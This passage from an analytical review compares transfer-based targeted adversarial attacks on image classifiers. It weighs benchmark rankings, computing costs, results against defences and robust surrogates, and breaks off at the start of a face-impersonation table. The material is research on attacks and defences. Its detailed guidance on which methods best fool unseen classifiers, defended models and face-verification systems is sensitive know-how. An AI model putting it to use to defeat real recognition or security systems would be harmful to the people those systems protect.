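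Everywhere helps CFM more consistently. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, adding it raised CFM's average from 60.9% to 69.8% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 12.7% to 26.8% with Inception-v3. Unlike self-universality, CFM keeps a large advantage after the attacker adds Everywhere, so CFM and Everywhere probably address different weaknesses.

Combining CFM with Everywhere also beat attacks that train a separate network to produce the perturbations. Over ten target classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the combination averaged 75.5%, compared with 59.8% for TTP, which trains one generator for each target class, and 47.3% for C-GSP, which trains one generator for all ten. Generators still have an advantage when an attacker needs many images for the same few classes, because once trained they can produce each image much faster than an iterative attack.

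## How do the methods rank when they are tested the same way?

L2T, which learns during the attack which 2D transformations to apply, ranks first by a wide margin in the targeted tests in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. Rendering on 3D objects (ODI) ranks much lower, with success rates far below those in earlier tests. The benchmark used the same test images, victim models and number of iterations for every attack, but it did not equalize computing time, and some of the published averages are misleading.

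### The 2026 benchmark

The team shrank the images of the ImageNet-compatible dataset from 299 to 224 pixels and used ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. Each iterative attack ran for 300 iterations with a step size of 1.6/255 and the usual budget of 16/255. They tested the adversarial images on 13 models, namely ResNet-50 itself, seven undefended victims and five defended ones. The undefended victims are three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

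The paper's success formula counts any wrong label, but its targeted results must count only the target class, because the scores on the adversarially trained victim are so low. That victim is wrong about 40% of the time even under weak attacks in the untargeted tests, yet every attack except OPS scores 0.3% or less on it in the targeted tests.

The first column of figures in the table below is the published average over all 13 models. The second column leaves out the surrogate, and the third leaves out both the surrogate and the defended victims. These two averages were calculated from the results for each model.

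| Attack | All 13 models | 12 victims | Seven undefended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 56.6% | 53.0% | 77.6% |
| Everywhere | 41.3% | 36.4% | 54.0% |
| Clean feature mixup (CFM) | 37.7% | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 37.7% | 33.8% | 23.7% |
| DeCoWA | 23.8% | 17.4% | 25.9% |
| Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) | 23.6% | 17.2% | 27.0% |
| ODI | 21.9% | 15.4% | 21.9% |
| Logit loss | 14.8% | 11.2% | 14.6% |
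| Self-universality | 10.8% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| IDAA | 8.7% | 6.6% | 11.3% |

The published average includes success on the surrogate, which isn't transfer. This can add up to 7.7 points, which is most of self-universality's 10.8%. Including it also ranks self-universality above IDAA, even though IDAA hits the target about twice as often on the undefended victims, because IDAA succeeds only 34.3% of the time on the surrogate.

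OPS and CFM tie in the published averages, but CFM's success rate is twice as high on undefended victim models. Excluding the surrogate, the five defended models account for more than half of OPS's total. On four of those five, no other attack in the table reaches 3%.

L2T beats the nine other methods on each of the seven undefended victim models, so it leads however the results are averaged. Its margin over Everywhere is always at least 15 points.

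The order of BSR, DeCoWA, OPS and ODI is much less certain. They are within about five points of each other on the undefended victims, and which comes first depends on the mix of victims. ODI averages 24.7% on the three convolutional victims, slightly ahead of the other three attacks, but only 19.8% on the transformers, where BSR and DeCoWA both reach about 30%. ODI would have ranked higher on a benchmark with more convolutional victims, as most earlier benchmarks had.

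### Do attacks designed for targets do better?

In Wang and colleagues' results, the four transformation attacks designed for targeted use (ODI, self-universality, IDAA and Everywhere) average 23.1% on the undefended victims. The five from untargeted research (L2T, OPS, DeCoWA, BSR, and STM, which mixes the image with a restyled copy) average 33.9%. Without L2T, the untargeted average falls to 22.9%, about the same as the targeted one. These results don't support the paper's claim that transformation attacks designed for targeted use generally outperform those from untargeted research.

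Only one of their three examples supports their further conclusion that attacks on a network's intermediate features consistently beat attacks on its final logits. CFM easily beats the logit loss. But FFT, which fine-tunes a finished adversarial image using the features of a middle layer, averages only 9.2% on the undefended victims, compared with 14.6% for the logit loss. The third example, the Poincaré distance with a triplet loss, averages 6.4% and works on the logits rather than intermediate features.

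It does seem to matter whether the loss function was designed for targeted attacks. The team tried two feature-based losses from untargeted research, ILPD and BFA, and their published average success rates are just 1.6% and 4.3%. Both also fail most of the time on the surrogate itself (14.2% and 24.8% success), so poor transfer is not the only problem. They may need more adaptation than the team gave them.

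Untargeted rankings turn out to be a poor guide to targeted ones. The same benchmark includes untargeted runs of L2T, OPS and BSR, with 10 iterations instead of 300. These are the averages on the seven undefended victims:

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% |

OPS ranks first in untargeted attacks but last in targeted ones, so a researcher who used the untargeted ranking to choose a transformation for targeted attacks would probably have picked the worst one tested. L2T and BSR are one point apart in untargeted attacks and 50 points apart in targeted ones.

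### Why does ODI score 21% here and 77% in its own paper?

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ODI succeeds against VGG-16 21.3% of the time in the benchmark, while Byun and colleagues reported 76.8%. The corresponding rates are 28.9% and 67.4% against Inception-v3, and 23.9% and 66.8% against MobileNet-v2. These gaps are too large to be sampling error.

An error in Byun's results is unlikely, because Liu, Peng and colleagues ran ODI independently and got 64.3% on Inception-v3. The benchmark's settings are a more likely cause, and several of them differ from Byun's:

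- **Image size.** Byun's team attacked 299-pixel images. At 224 pixels, the attacker has 44% fewer values to change within the same budget, and the picture has less detail to lose when the renderer tilts or shrinks it.
- **Step size.** Byun's team used 2/255 instead of 1.6/255. This probably matters least, since earlier tests found that targeted success hardly depends on the step size.
- **VGG variant.** Byun's VGG-16 includes batch normalisation, while the benchmark lists only "VGG-16". A difference here could affect that one victim but not Inception-v3 or MobileNet-v2.
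- **Saved images.** The benchmark's authors recommend saving adversarial images as ordinary files before testing them, which rounds each value to a whole number. In Byun's attack, the values start as whole numbers and move in steps of 2, so rounding would change nothing. In the benchmark, resizing and the step of 1.6 both produce fractions, but rounding moves a value by at most half a level, against a budget of 16.
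- **Pretrained weights.** The benchmark's authors recommend the newer weights for ResNet models in torchvision, a widely used software library. These come from training with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. If the team followed its own advice, its ResNet-50 is a different surrogate from the one in most earlier papers.
- **Loss function.** Byun's team used the logit loss. Wang and colleagues leave the detailed settings of each attack to their code. If they ran ODI with cross-entropy, that alone could cost a lot.

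Other attacks besides ODI also do worse in the benchmark. In the 2020 tests in *On Success and Simplicity*, the logit loss succeeded 62.7% of the time from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, compared with 22.8% in the benchmark. In tests by Liu, Peng and colleagues, ODI, BSR and DeCoWA each averaged between 73% and 77% on seven convolutional victims, but in the benchmark they average between 19% and 25% on three. The two sets of victims differ, but such similar drops suggest a shared cause rather than a fault in one team's version of ODI.

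The logit loss also succeeds only 57.2% of the time on the surrogate itself, where it was nearly perfect in 2020. This result doesn't involve a victim model, so the cause must lie in the surrogate, the images or the attack. New surrogate weights would be a natural explanation, because the logit loss only raises the target's score, and other classes might rise along with it on a differently trained network. *The Scissors Effect* provides weaker support for this explanation. It examines how resizing goes from helping transfer to harming it as the surrogate becomes more robust, but the harmful cases involve adversarially trained surrogates, and the newer ResNet-50 was not adversarially trained.

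None of this proves which setting is responsible. L2T still reaches 80.5% on VGG-16, so the benchmark's conditions don't rule out strong transfer. Finding the cause would require starting from Byun's settings and changing them one at a time, beginning with the surrogate's weights.

Until then, both ODI's score and its place in the ranking are doubtful. On VGG-16, ODI does slightly worse here than the plain logit loss, but in Byun's tests it beat the logit loss with random resizing (DI) by 14.6 points on the same pair.

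### Trained generators and retrained surrogates

Wang's team also tested attacks that do most of their computing before the attacker picks an image. One kind uses a generator, a network that turns a photograph into a perturbation in a single pass. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how to train one. The attacker runs a large set of clean photographs through the generator, clips the results to the budget, and feeds them to a fixed classifier. Training adjusts the generator until the classifier gives the wrong answers the attacker wants.

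TTP trains a separate generator for each target class. Each generator learns to make the surrogate's outputs for perturbed photographs resemble its outputs for real pictures of the target class, rather than only to raise that class's score. TTP also matches the pattern of similarities between images. The attacker therefore needs pictures of every target class as well as ordinary training photographs. If a test set assigns different targets to different images, the attacker needs a generator for every target class that appears.

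M3D trains its generator against two surrogate classifiers. It is based on a theoretical result that links transfer to the attack's error on the surrogates and the largest disagreement between them. The generator learns to reduce both so that it doesn't rely on patterns that only one classifier responds to.

The other way to prepare for an attack is to change the surrogate. SASD-WS retrains it to favour weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, and also trains it on its own outputs. It then rescales the weights so that a single network approximates an average over many pruned copies. MBA fine-tunes the surrogate once and samples several slightly different versions from that run, which the attacker attacks together.

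| Method | All 13 models | Seven undefended victims | Needs beyond an ordinary surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3D | 46.8% | 61.9% | Training photographs, a trained generator, a second classifier |
| SASD-WS | 42.2% | 54.2% | Training photographs, a retrained surrogate |
| MBA | 40.5% | 53.1% | Training photographs, a fine-tuned surrogate |
| TTP | 29.9% | 36.6% | Photographs of each target class, a trained generator for each |

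M3D beats every attack in the first table except L2T, though it does beat L2T on VGG-16 (89.2% against 80.5%). SASD-WS and MBA perform about as well as Everywhere, which needs no training. An attacker could combine retraining the surrogate with transforming the input, for example by running L2T or ODI on the retrained surrogate, but these results don't show how well that would work.

Averages for attacks on several surrogates at once need particular care. In its untargeted ensemble tests, the team used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates, all of which are also among the 13 test models. Judging by the results, the team seems to have used the same four in its targeted tests of a simple ensemble. The simple ensemble's published average is 26.2%, higher than ODI's, but 99% of that total comes from those four networks. On the transformers, it averages 0.6%, compared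 with 19.8% for ODI. Leaving out ResNet-50 alone would not correct the published average.

A generator's rank depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In untargeted tests on Inception-v3, Zhao and colleagues found that DI beat the generator TTP by 46.4% to 42.2% at a budget of 8/255, but TTP won by 89.0% to 69.8% at 16/255. They suggest that TTP needs to draw recognisable features of the target class, which is difficult with a very small perturbation.

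This helps to explain a result in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, the 2023 paper that introduced the TA-Bench benchmark. With a budget of 8/255 and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the victims correctly classified an average of 77.9% of the images from TTP, but only 31.1% of those made with a combination of input transformations and momentum. All five types of generator tested did worse than this combination. The test also put TTP at a disadvantage by counting any mistake as a success, since TTP aims for one particular class.

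### How much computing does each attack get?

Part of L2T's lead may come from using more computing time. If the benchmark kept L2T's original settings, a 300-iteration attack would compute up to 67,500 gradients per image, compared with 300 for ODI. At the speed Liang and colleagues measured, computing that many would take about four minutes, while ODI took six seconds in Byun's tests on a different graphics card. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting computational cost, but they don't list running times or gradients per step in their own tables.

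OPS normally uses 200 copies per step, nearly as many as L2T, yet on undefended victims it does no better than BSR with its usual 20. The choice of transformations must therefore matter as well as the number of gradients. One could measure how much by giving BSR, ODI and L2T the same number of gradients, or by running each for the same amount of time.

The TA-Bench team made this kind of matched comparison for variance tuning (VT), which corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby images. They compared VT with a simpler attack that adds the same random noise and computes the same number of gradients per step, but only averages them. The simpler attack fooled the victim models more often. The same happened with IR and TAIG, two other methods that average over changed copies of the image. The team concluded that these methods probably work mostly because of the averaging, not because of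 the more elaborate ideas behind them.

Nobody has compared ODI with VT, which computes six gradients per step, to ODI that simply averages the gradients from six ordinary renders. If the TA-Bench result carries over, simple averaging might do as well or better.

Zhao and colleagues compared DI, TI, SI, VT and Admix at equal numbers of copies, again in untargeted attacks. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of their convolutional networks classified correctly, and a budget of 16/255. From Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, VT with 20 copies scored 68.6% and DI with a single copy scored 65.4%, so VT seems better. With 20 copies each, DI reached 76.5%. In their main comparison, with five copies per step and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI was best on all four ordinary victims:

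| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| VT | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| SI | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| Admix | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

They explain the order by how much each method varies the input, which they measure by the change in the surrogate's top logit. DI has the largest value (0.23), followed by TI (0.0017), SI (0.00039), VT (0.000091) and Admix (−0.035). These values match the first and last places in the transfer ranking but not much in between. DI's value is about 135 times TI's, yet the two methods are only two points apart on DenseNet-121. VT has a smaller value than SI but transfers better to every victim.

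Admix ranked last, but the team had reduced every attack to its main idea, which for Admix is adding a faint second photograph. The published method combines this with five brightness levels. The result therefore shows that the added photograph contributes little by itself, not that the full Admix method is worse than SI.

Counting copies doesn't fully measure computation either, because rendering a copy takes much longer than resizing one. Running time reflects this difference but also depends on the graphics card and the efficiency of the code, so it makes sense to report both.

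### Gains that disappear on top of a strong baseline

A new method can look impressive because it was added to a weak attack. TA-Bench tested this on a large scale, using ten networks in turn as the surrogate and testing each surrogate's adversarial images on the other nine. Each attack ran for 100 iterations with a budget of 8/255. The main measure is the victims' average accuracy on the adversarial images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

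The victim models were still 91.6% accurate under the plain iterated attack. The best combination of standard aids cut this to 42.4%. It adds random noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, applies DI, shifts the image, and uses a variant of momentum. TI usually blurs the gradient instead of shifting the image, but the team used actual shifts because they found that these worked better. This agrees with the doubts about whether blurring is a good substitute for shifting.

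They then added more specialised attacks to both the plain attack and the combination. One of these, NAA, disrupts the internal features that matter most to the surrogate. Adding it to the plain attack cut the victims' accuracy by about 19 points, from 91.6% to 72.7%, but adding it to the combination raised accuracy slightly, from 42.4% to 42.6%.

More transformations don't always help. Adding SI to the combination raised the victims' accuracy to 43.1%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.1%. The team suggests that so many changes at once make the input too unlike an ordinary photograph. They used default settings throughout, so milder versions might have helped.

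Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking within a category hardly changed when they combined its attacks with a well-known attack from another category, either DI or momentum. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but both findings can hold if one extra aid leaves most of the overfitting in place and five remove most of it, so that the specialised attack has little left to fix. Self-universality follows a similar pattern among targeted attacks. It adds several points to some baselines but about one point or less to Everywhere.

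The choice of surrogate can also change the ranking. When TA-Bench added feature-based attacks to the plain attack, FIA was best from ResNet-50 and VGG-19, but NAA was best from the other eight surrogates. The 2026 targeted benchmark uses mainly ResNet-50, so its ranking may not hold when the surrogate is a transformer.

Transformers are often good surrogates. With a method that favours gradients through skip connections, adversarial images made on the transformer ViT-B reduced the average accuracy of TA-Bench's victims to 28.8%, compared with 32.0% for images made on ResNet-50. But in S4ST's tests, targeted attacks on convolutional victims did much worse when the surrogate was ViT than when it was ResNet-50. The two tests differ in almost every setting, including the goal of the attack, so neither is a reliable guide to choosing a surrogate under the other's conditions.

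### Does the same budget mean the same visible change?

The budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, but two attacks within the same budget can alter the picture by very different amounts. For example, one may change most values by 5 and another by 16. Zhao and colleagues measured the overall change with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the average squared change grows. It was 28.1 decibels for the plain attack, 28.0 for DI and 25.8 for TTP, so TTP's average squared change was about 65% larger than DI's.

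Ten graduate students also noticed differences in visual quality when they compared 3,000 pairs of adversarial images from the different attacks, and they judged the generators' images to be the worst. Some of the generators' success at 16/255 may therefore come from using more of the perturbation budget. DI scores almost the same as the plain attack on the signal-to-noise measure, but worse on a measure that compares whole collections of images.

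ODI wasn't among the 23 attacks in this study. Its perturbations may well look different from DI's, because its gradients come from bent, tilted and unevenly lit copies of the picture. A comparison of ODI with L2T or S4ST at the same budget could usefully measure visible change as well as success rates.

### Rules for a fairer comparison

The three benchmarks lead to several practical rules beyond matching the computation and using strong baselines.

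Plotting success against iterations avoids having to choose a single stopping point, which can favour attacks that converge quickly or those that improve slowly. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks peaked within about 10 iterations and could then get worse. In a small targeted test, momentum without input diversification (DI) never passed 3% success and also declined with more iterations, while a variant that looks one step ahead reached 9.4%. Targeted attacks with DI keep improving for hundreds of iterations, so no single number of iterations suits both kinds of attack.

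TA-Bench chose each method's settings on 500 images outside the test set. It also tested the finished attacks on 15 victim models not used for tuning, and its conclusions mostly held. This answers the objection to Byun's object and camera comparisons, which used the same victim models as the final scores.

Victims should be tested as working systems, which usually resize and crop an image before classifying it. When the TA-Bench team included each victim's standard preparation, average accuracy under the plain attack rose from 86.2% to 87.8%, so leaving it out makes victims look slightly more vulnerable than they are. The rule about saving images also makes the test more realistic, but it needs to be more specific. Wang and colleagues allow both PNG and JPEG files. JPEG discards fine detail, including some of the perturbation, whereas PNG keeps every rounded value, so attacks saved in different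 formats are not tested the same way.

Wang's team advises against ranking transformations, losses and generators against each other, because an attacker can use several of them together. They would rather compare attacks within a category and then check which categories combine well. This is a sensible way to find out why an attack works. But someone choosing an attack, or defending against the strongest one, still needs to compare complete attacks across categories, with the computation, data and models each one requires reported alongside the results.

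Comparisons should report uncertainty and measure more than whether each attack succeeded. Zhao's team repeated their tests five times on sets of 1,000 images and found standard deviations of up to 1.3 percentage points for the randomized attacks. A gap like the 0.2 points between DeCoWA and BSR in the 2026 averages is therefore no basis for a ranking. *The Scissors Effect* goes further and gives 95% intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the images while keeping each image's results under the compared settings together. This accounts for some images being easy for every attack.

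The success rate also doesn't measure how close failed attacks came to succeeding, which matters when most attacks fail. Gu and colleagues describe an alternative that records where the target class ranks among all the victim model's scores. An attack that moves the target class from 800th place to second and one that leaves it at 800th both count as failures in every table above, but the first is much closer to working.

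## When does input diversification stop helping?

Input diversification does little against most hardened victim models. In the 2026 benchmark, L2T had an average targeted success rate of 77.6% on undefended victims but 0.2% on an adversarially trained one. Random resizing can also weaken an attack when the surrogate is adversarially trained. In a separate study of untargeted attacks, it lowered the success rate in that setting from 76.0% to 65.7%.

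### Five defended victims

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks in their benchmark on five defences:

- Adversarial training adds adversarial images to the training data.
- HGD puts a denoising network in front of the classifier. The network learns to clean an image so that the classifier responds as it would to the original photograph. This type of defence won the 2017 contest.
- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.
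- NRP also cleans the image with a network first. This purifier learns from perturbations that distort an image's features, so its training doesn't depend on one particular classifier.
- Diffusion purification adds enough noise to drown out much of the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images.

These are the targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. M3D is the trained generator from the benchmark, and the first column of numbers is the average over the undefended victim models.

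| Attack | Undefended | HGD | NRP | Diffusion purification | Randomised smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 77.6% | 86.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| M3D | 61.9% | 80.2% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | 54.0% | 56.3% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CFM | 47.6% | 54.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ODI | 21.9% | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
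| OPS | 23.7% | 70.0% | 48.8% | 39.1% | 36.3% | 45.2% |

HGD offers almost no protection. Every attack in the table hits the target more often on HGD than on the average undefended victim. Perhaps the denoiser learned to remove only the perturbations of simpler attacks, or the classifier behind it is easy to attack. The benchmark has no result for the same classifier without the denoiser, so we can't tell how much the denoiser helps.

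The other four defences stop nearly all attacks except OPS. A success rate of 0.1% is no better than chance, since picking among 1,000 classes at random would hit the target about once in 1,000 images.

A defended model can still mislabel images when the targeted success rate is low. In the benchmark's untargeted tests of L2T, the classifier behind NRP misclassified 80.2% of images and the adversarially trained model misclassified 48.6%. L2T probably didn't cause most of the adversarially trained model's errors, because that model misclassifies about 40% of images even under weak attacks.

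### Is the OPS result real?

OPS scores higher on every defended model (at least 36.3%) than on any undefended victim (at most 34.3%, on the transformer Visformer). No other attack in the benchmark comes close to this pattern.

There are reasons to take the result seriously. OPS averages gradients over copies with random noise added, and randomised smoothing and diffusion purification also add noise to the image, so a perturbation that survives noise during the attack might also survive these defences. OPS also beat every other input transformation on all five defences in the untargeted tests. But the noise argument does not cover adversarially trained models, which add no noise when they classify an image. OPS supposedly reaches 45.2% against adversarial training, more than twice its 19.7% on an ordinary VGG-16.

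The defended part of the OPS row may also contain a counting error. If it counted any wrong label as a success, the numbers would be unremarkable. SSM, an attack that randomly rescales the frequencies in an image, has untargeted success rates of 46.0% on the adversarially trained model, 72.9% on HGD, 36.5% on smoothing and 35.0% on diffusion purification. The targeted rates for OPS are 45.2%, 70.0%, 36.3% and 39.1%. The rates differ much more on NRP (75.3% against 48.8%), and similar results on the other defenses don't prove an error.

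No one seems to have independently replicated the targeted result. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) includes a variant of OPS, but it pushes images away from their true label rather than towards a chosen one. The quickest check would be to list the labels that the adversarially trained model gives the finished OPS images. If the published figure is right, about 450 of the 1,000 images will get their assigned target label. The result would be much more convincing if it held up on a second adversarially trained model with newly drawn targets. Until then, it would be unwise to conclude that OPS defeats these defences.

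### Why do adversarially trained models ignore these attacks?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, discuss an explanation based on features, the patterns in an image that a network responds to. Some features are fragile, meaning that small perturbations can easily change them, while others are robust and hardly change. An ordinary network can use both kinds, but adversarial training makes a network rely more on the robust ones. An attack on an ordinary surrogate can raise the target's logit most easily by changing fragile features, which have little effect on an adversarially trained victim.

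Resizing or rendering the image doesn't solve this problem, because the surrogate still uses the same learned features to classify every transformed copy. A fragile feature may survive every resize and still have no effect on the victim's prediction. This would explain why ODI without variance tuning never exceeded a 1.7% success rate on an adversarially trained victim.

*The Scissors Effect* isolates the contribution of random resizing in untargeted attacks. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding resizing raised the success rate against Swin, a transformer, from 41.2% to 54.2%. With two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 as surrogates, it added only 1.3 and 1.1 percentage points.

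Changing the surrogate seems to work better. Springer and colleagues attacked adversarially trained victim models using a series of ResNet-50 surrogates, each trained to resist larger perturbations than the last. Adversarial images made with the ordinary surrogate did not transfer, but targeted success rose substantially as the surrogates became more robust.

### Resizing with a robust surrogate

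*The Scissors Effect* mainly examines a separate problem with robust surrogates. Its experiments varied only the surrogate and the probability of resizing. The attack was untargeted and used momentum, 10 iterations and a budget of 16/255. Its version of DI shrinks the image to between 90% and 100% of its width and pads it back to full size. The team used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and repeated the randomized runs five times.

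These are the success rates for an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, with DI applied at every step or not at all:

| Surrogate | DI | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | ConvNeXt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 51.9% | 34.9% | 40.9% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary | On | 66.5% | 49.2% | 54.1% | 64.6% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Off | 86.0% | 82.3% | 68.6% | 66.9% | 76.0% |
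| Adversarially trained | On | 80.9% | 75.5% | 55.5% | 50.7% | 65.7% |

DI helps the ordinary surrogate and hurts the robust one on every victim, by margins too large to be sampling error. With DI, the robust surrogate still beats the ordinary one by 7 points, so an attacker who forgets to turn resizing off loses only part of the benefit of a better surrogate. Someone who tests a defence using the robust surrogate with DI would overestimate the defence's strength.

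To see how much robustness it takes, the team used six versions of ResNet-50 that differ in the size of the perturbations they were trained to resist. The table shows success without DI, and the change in percentage points when the attack uses it:

| Training budget | Swin, DI off | Change with DI | ViT, DI off | Change with DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 41.2% | +13.0 | 34.4% | +16.0 |
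| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | −5.5 | 91.8% | −0.7 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | −6.9 | 90.0% | +0.1 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | −12.5 | 87.8% | −5.7 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | −10.9 | 78.8% | −7.4 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | −6.6 | 62.6% | −9.7 |

Even the slightest adversarial training of the surrogate raises attack success by 47 points against Swin and 57 against ViT, several times the gain from using DI with an ordinary surrogate. Whether resizing hurts attacks from such a lightly trained surrogate depends on the victim model. Against ViT, resizing has no detectable effect until the training budget reaches 2/255.

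On robust surrogates, most of the harm from DI comes from resizing. Tested separately, resizing lowered success by 9.7 points on average and shifting lowered it by 2.3. On ordinary surrogates, both helped, with resizing adding 4.4 points and shifting 8.5. The blur used in TI did more damage than either part of DI. In a smaller test of transfer from a robust surrogate to Swin, TI reduced success from 67.6% to 49.2%.

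Other transformations may be safe with a robust surrogate. Adding DI to ten existing attacks lowered the success rate of all ten when the surrogate was robust, though several of the drops were too small to be reliable. Before DI was added, plain momentum succeeded against Swin 42.2% of the time from the robust surrogate, compared with 46.1% for the block-based attack SIA. This comparison covers only one victim, so it doesn't establish that SIA helps, but it is a reason not to extend the warning about resizing to every kind of input diversification.

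### Averaging removes noise that a robust surrogate doesn't have

The proposed explanation is that resizing in DI hurts the attack by moving the gradient away from its original direction, but averaging over differently resized copies helps by cancelling random noise in the gradient. An ordinary network's gradient changes a good deal when the image changes very slightly, so there is a lot of noise to cancel. The gradient of an adversarially trained network is much steadier, so there is less noise to cancel.

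The team measured both effects by averaging the gradients from 20 resized copies. Resizing displaced the gradient by about the same amount on both ResNet-50s, 93% of its length on the ordinary network and 92% on the robust one. On the ordinary network, the average had only about 6% as much noise as a single unresized gradient. On the robust network, it had 38% more noise than a single unresized gradient, because random resizing added more variation than averaging removed.

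A simplified model turns this into a formula. Suppose the gradient consists of a useful signal plus random noise, and let $\rho$ be the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The alignment between the attack's direction and the useful one is

$$A_{\text{plain}}=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{DI}}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+b/\rho}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the angle by which resizing rotates the signal, and $b$ describes how much noise remains after resizing and averaging. With illustrative values of $c = 0.95$ and $b \approx 0.07$, DI raises the predicted alignment from 0.71 to 0.92 for the ordinary ResNet-50, which has a measured $\rho$ of about 1. It lowers the alignment from 0.99 to 0.95 for the robust ResNet-50, which has a $\rho$ of about 37.

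The formula shows that a reversal is possible, but it doesn't predict real results well. With constants measured on real networks, it predicted that DI would hurt attacks from all seven surrogates in a held-out test, but DI helped five of them by 10 to 23 points. The surrogate with a training budget of 8/255 also doesn't fit the explanation. Its gradient is as noisy as an ordinary network's, so DI should help, but it lowers the attack's success on both victims.

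A simpler rule did better. It turns DI off when the gradient stays similar under small changes to the image, with an average cosine above 0.92 for changes of at most 1/255. The rule correctly predicted whether DI would help or hurt on all seven held-out surrogates. But over 27 cases that include smaller images, it was right only 21 times. A rule that turns DI off for adversarially trained surrogates was right equally often, so the measurement doesn't help an attacker who already knows how the surrogate was trained.

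### Does the reversal carry over to targeted attacks?

The main experiments were untargeted, and the one targeted test was very weak. The team gave each photograph a random target class and ran the momentum attack with and without DI:

| Surrogate | Victim | DI off | DI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Swin | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin | 2.7% | 1.8% |
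| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 5.2% | 3.6% |

The effects go in the same direction as in the untargeted results, but the paper's conclusion that the effect doesn't depend on the attacker's goal goes too far. The largest drop is 16 images in 1,000, and the attacks hardly work in any of the four cases. Current targeted attacks also run for hundreds of iterations, and the extra overfitting from those iterations could make resizing useful again even when the gradient has little noise.

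Springer and colleagues did run strong targeted attacks from robust surrogates, with the logit loss, 300 iterations, momentum, TI and DI. Their "slightly robust" ResNet-50 had learned to resist perturbations with a total length (the square root of the summed squares) of at most 0.1. Spread evenly over a 224-pixel image, that is less than a tenth of one level on the 0–255 scale. The targeted success rates for five of their ten victims were:

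| Surrogate's training budget | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The 11.2% and 26.7% for CLIP are striking because it learned to match pictures with captions and was never trained on ImageNet labels. The best amount of robustness in the source network is about 0.1 for convolutional victims and larger for transformers. Springer et al. suggest that a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, whereas a very robust one uses too few of the fragile features that ordinary victims still rely on.

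The surrogate's robustness also affects which loss works better. At a training budget of 1, cross-entropy beat the logit loss on seven of the eight convolutional victims, including VGG-16 (69.3% versus 62.4%). The logit loss's usual advantage may therefore depend on using an ordinary surrogate.

These results are compatible with *The Scissors Effect*, because every attack by Springer's team included random resizing and TI, and their success rates might have been higher or much lower without them. Springer's surrogates were also trained to resist perturbations of limited total length, while *The Scissors Effect* used surrogates trained to resist perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel value and doesn't extend its claim to surrogates like Springer's.

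The closest evidence from targeted attacks comes from the CFM tests by Byun's team, and it is mixed. With their mildly robust surrogate, ODI did better than RDI without CFM but worse with it. Neither comparison includes an attack without any transformation. Running a 300-iteration logit attack from Springer's slightly robust ResNet-50 with and without DI would test the reversal directly.

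## Does it work outside the standard test images?

Targeted attacks carry over to other tasks and to printed objects, but most of the evidence comes from small tests. The best attack against one commercial image-labelling service succeeded on 18 of 100 images. Classifiers other than the surrogate labelled printed 3D objects as the target class in 38% to 52% of video frames on average, depending on the surrogate.

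### Face verification

A face-verification model decides whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each face into a list of features and accepts the pair if the two lists are close enough. In an impersonation attack, the attacker alters one photograph so that the model matches it to somebody else. In a dodging attack, the attacker alters it so that the model no longer matches it to other pictures of the same person. Impersonation is closer to a targeted attack because the features must move towards one particular face.

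Byun and colleagues tried both on 500 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of face photographs. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained with ArcFace, a method for learning face features, and the loss was the squared distance between the two lists of features. The perturbation budget was 16/255 for impersonation and 8/255 for dodging. ODI used only the pillow, with camera angles up to 25°. These are the impersonation success rates on the three victim models:

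| Attack | CurricularFace (ResNet-100) | ArcFace (GhostNet) | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
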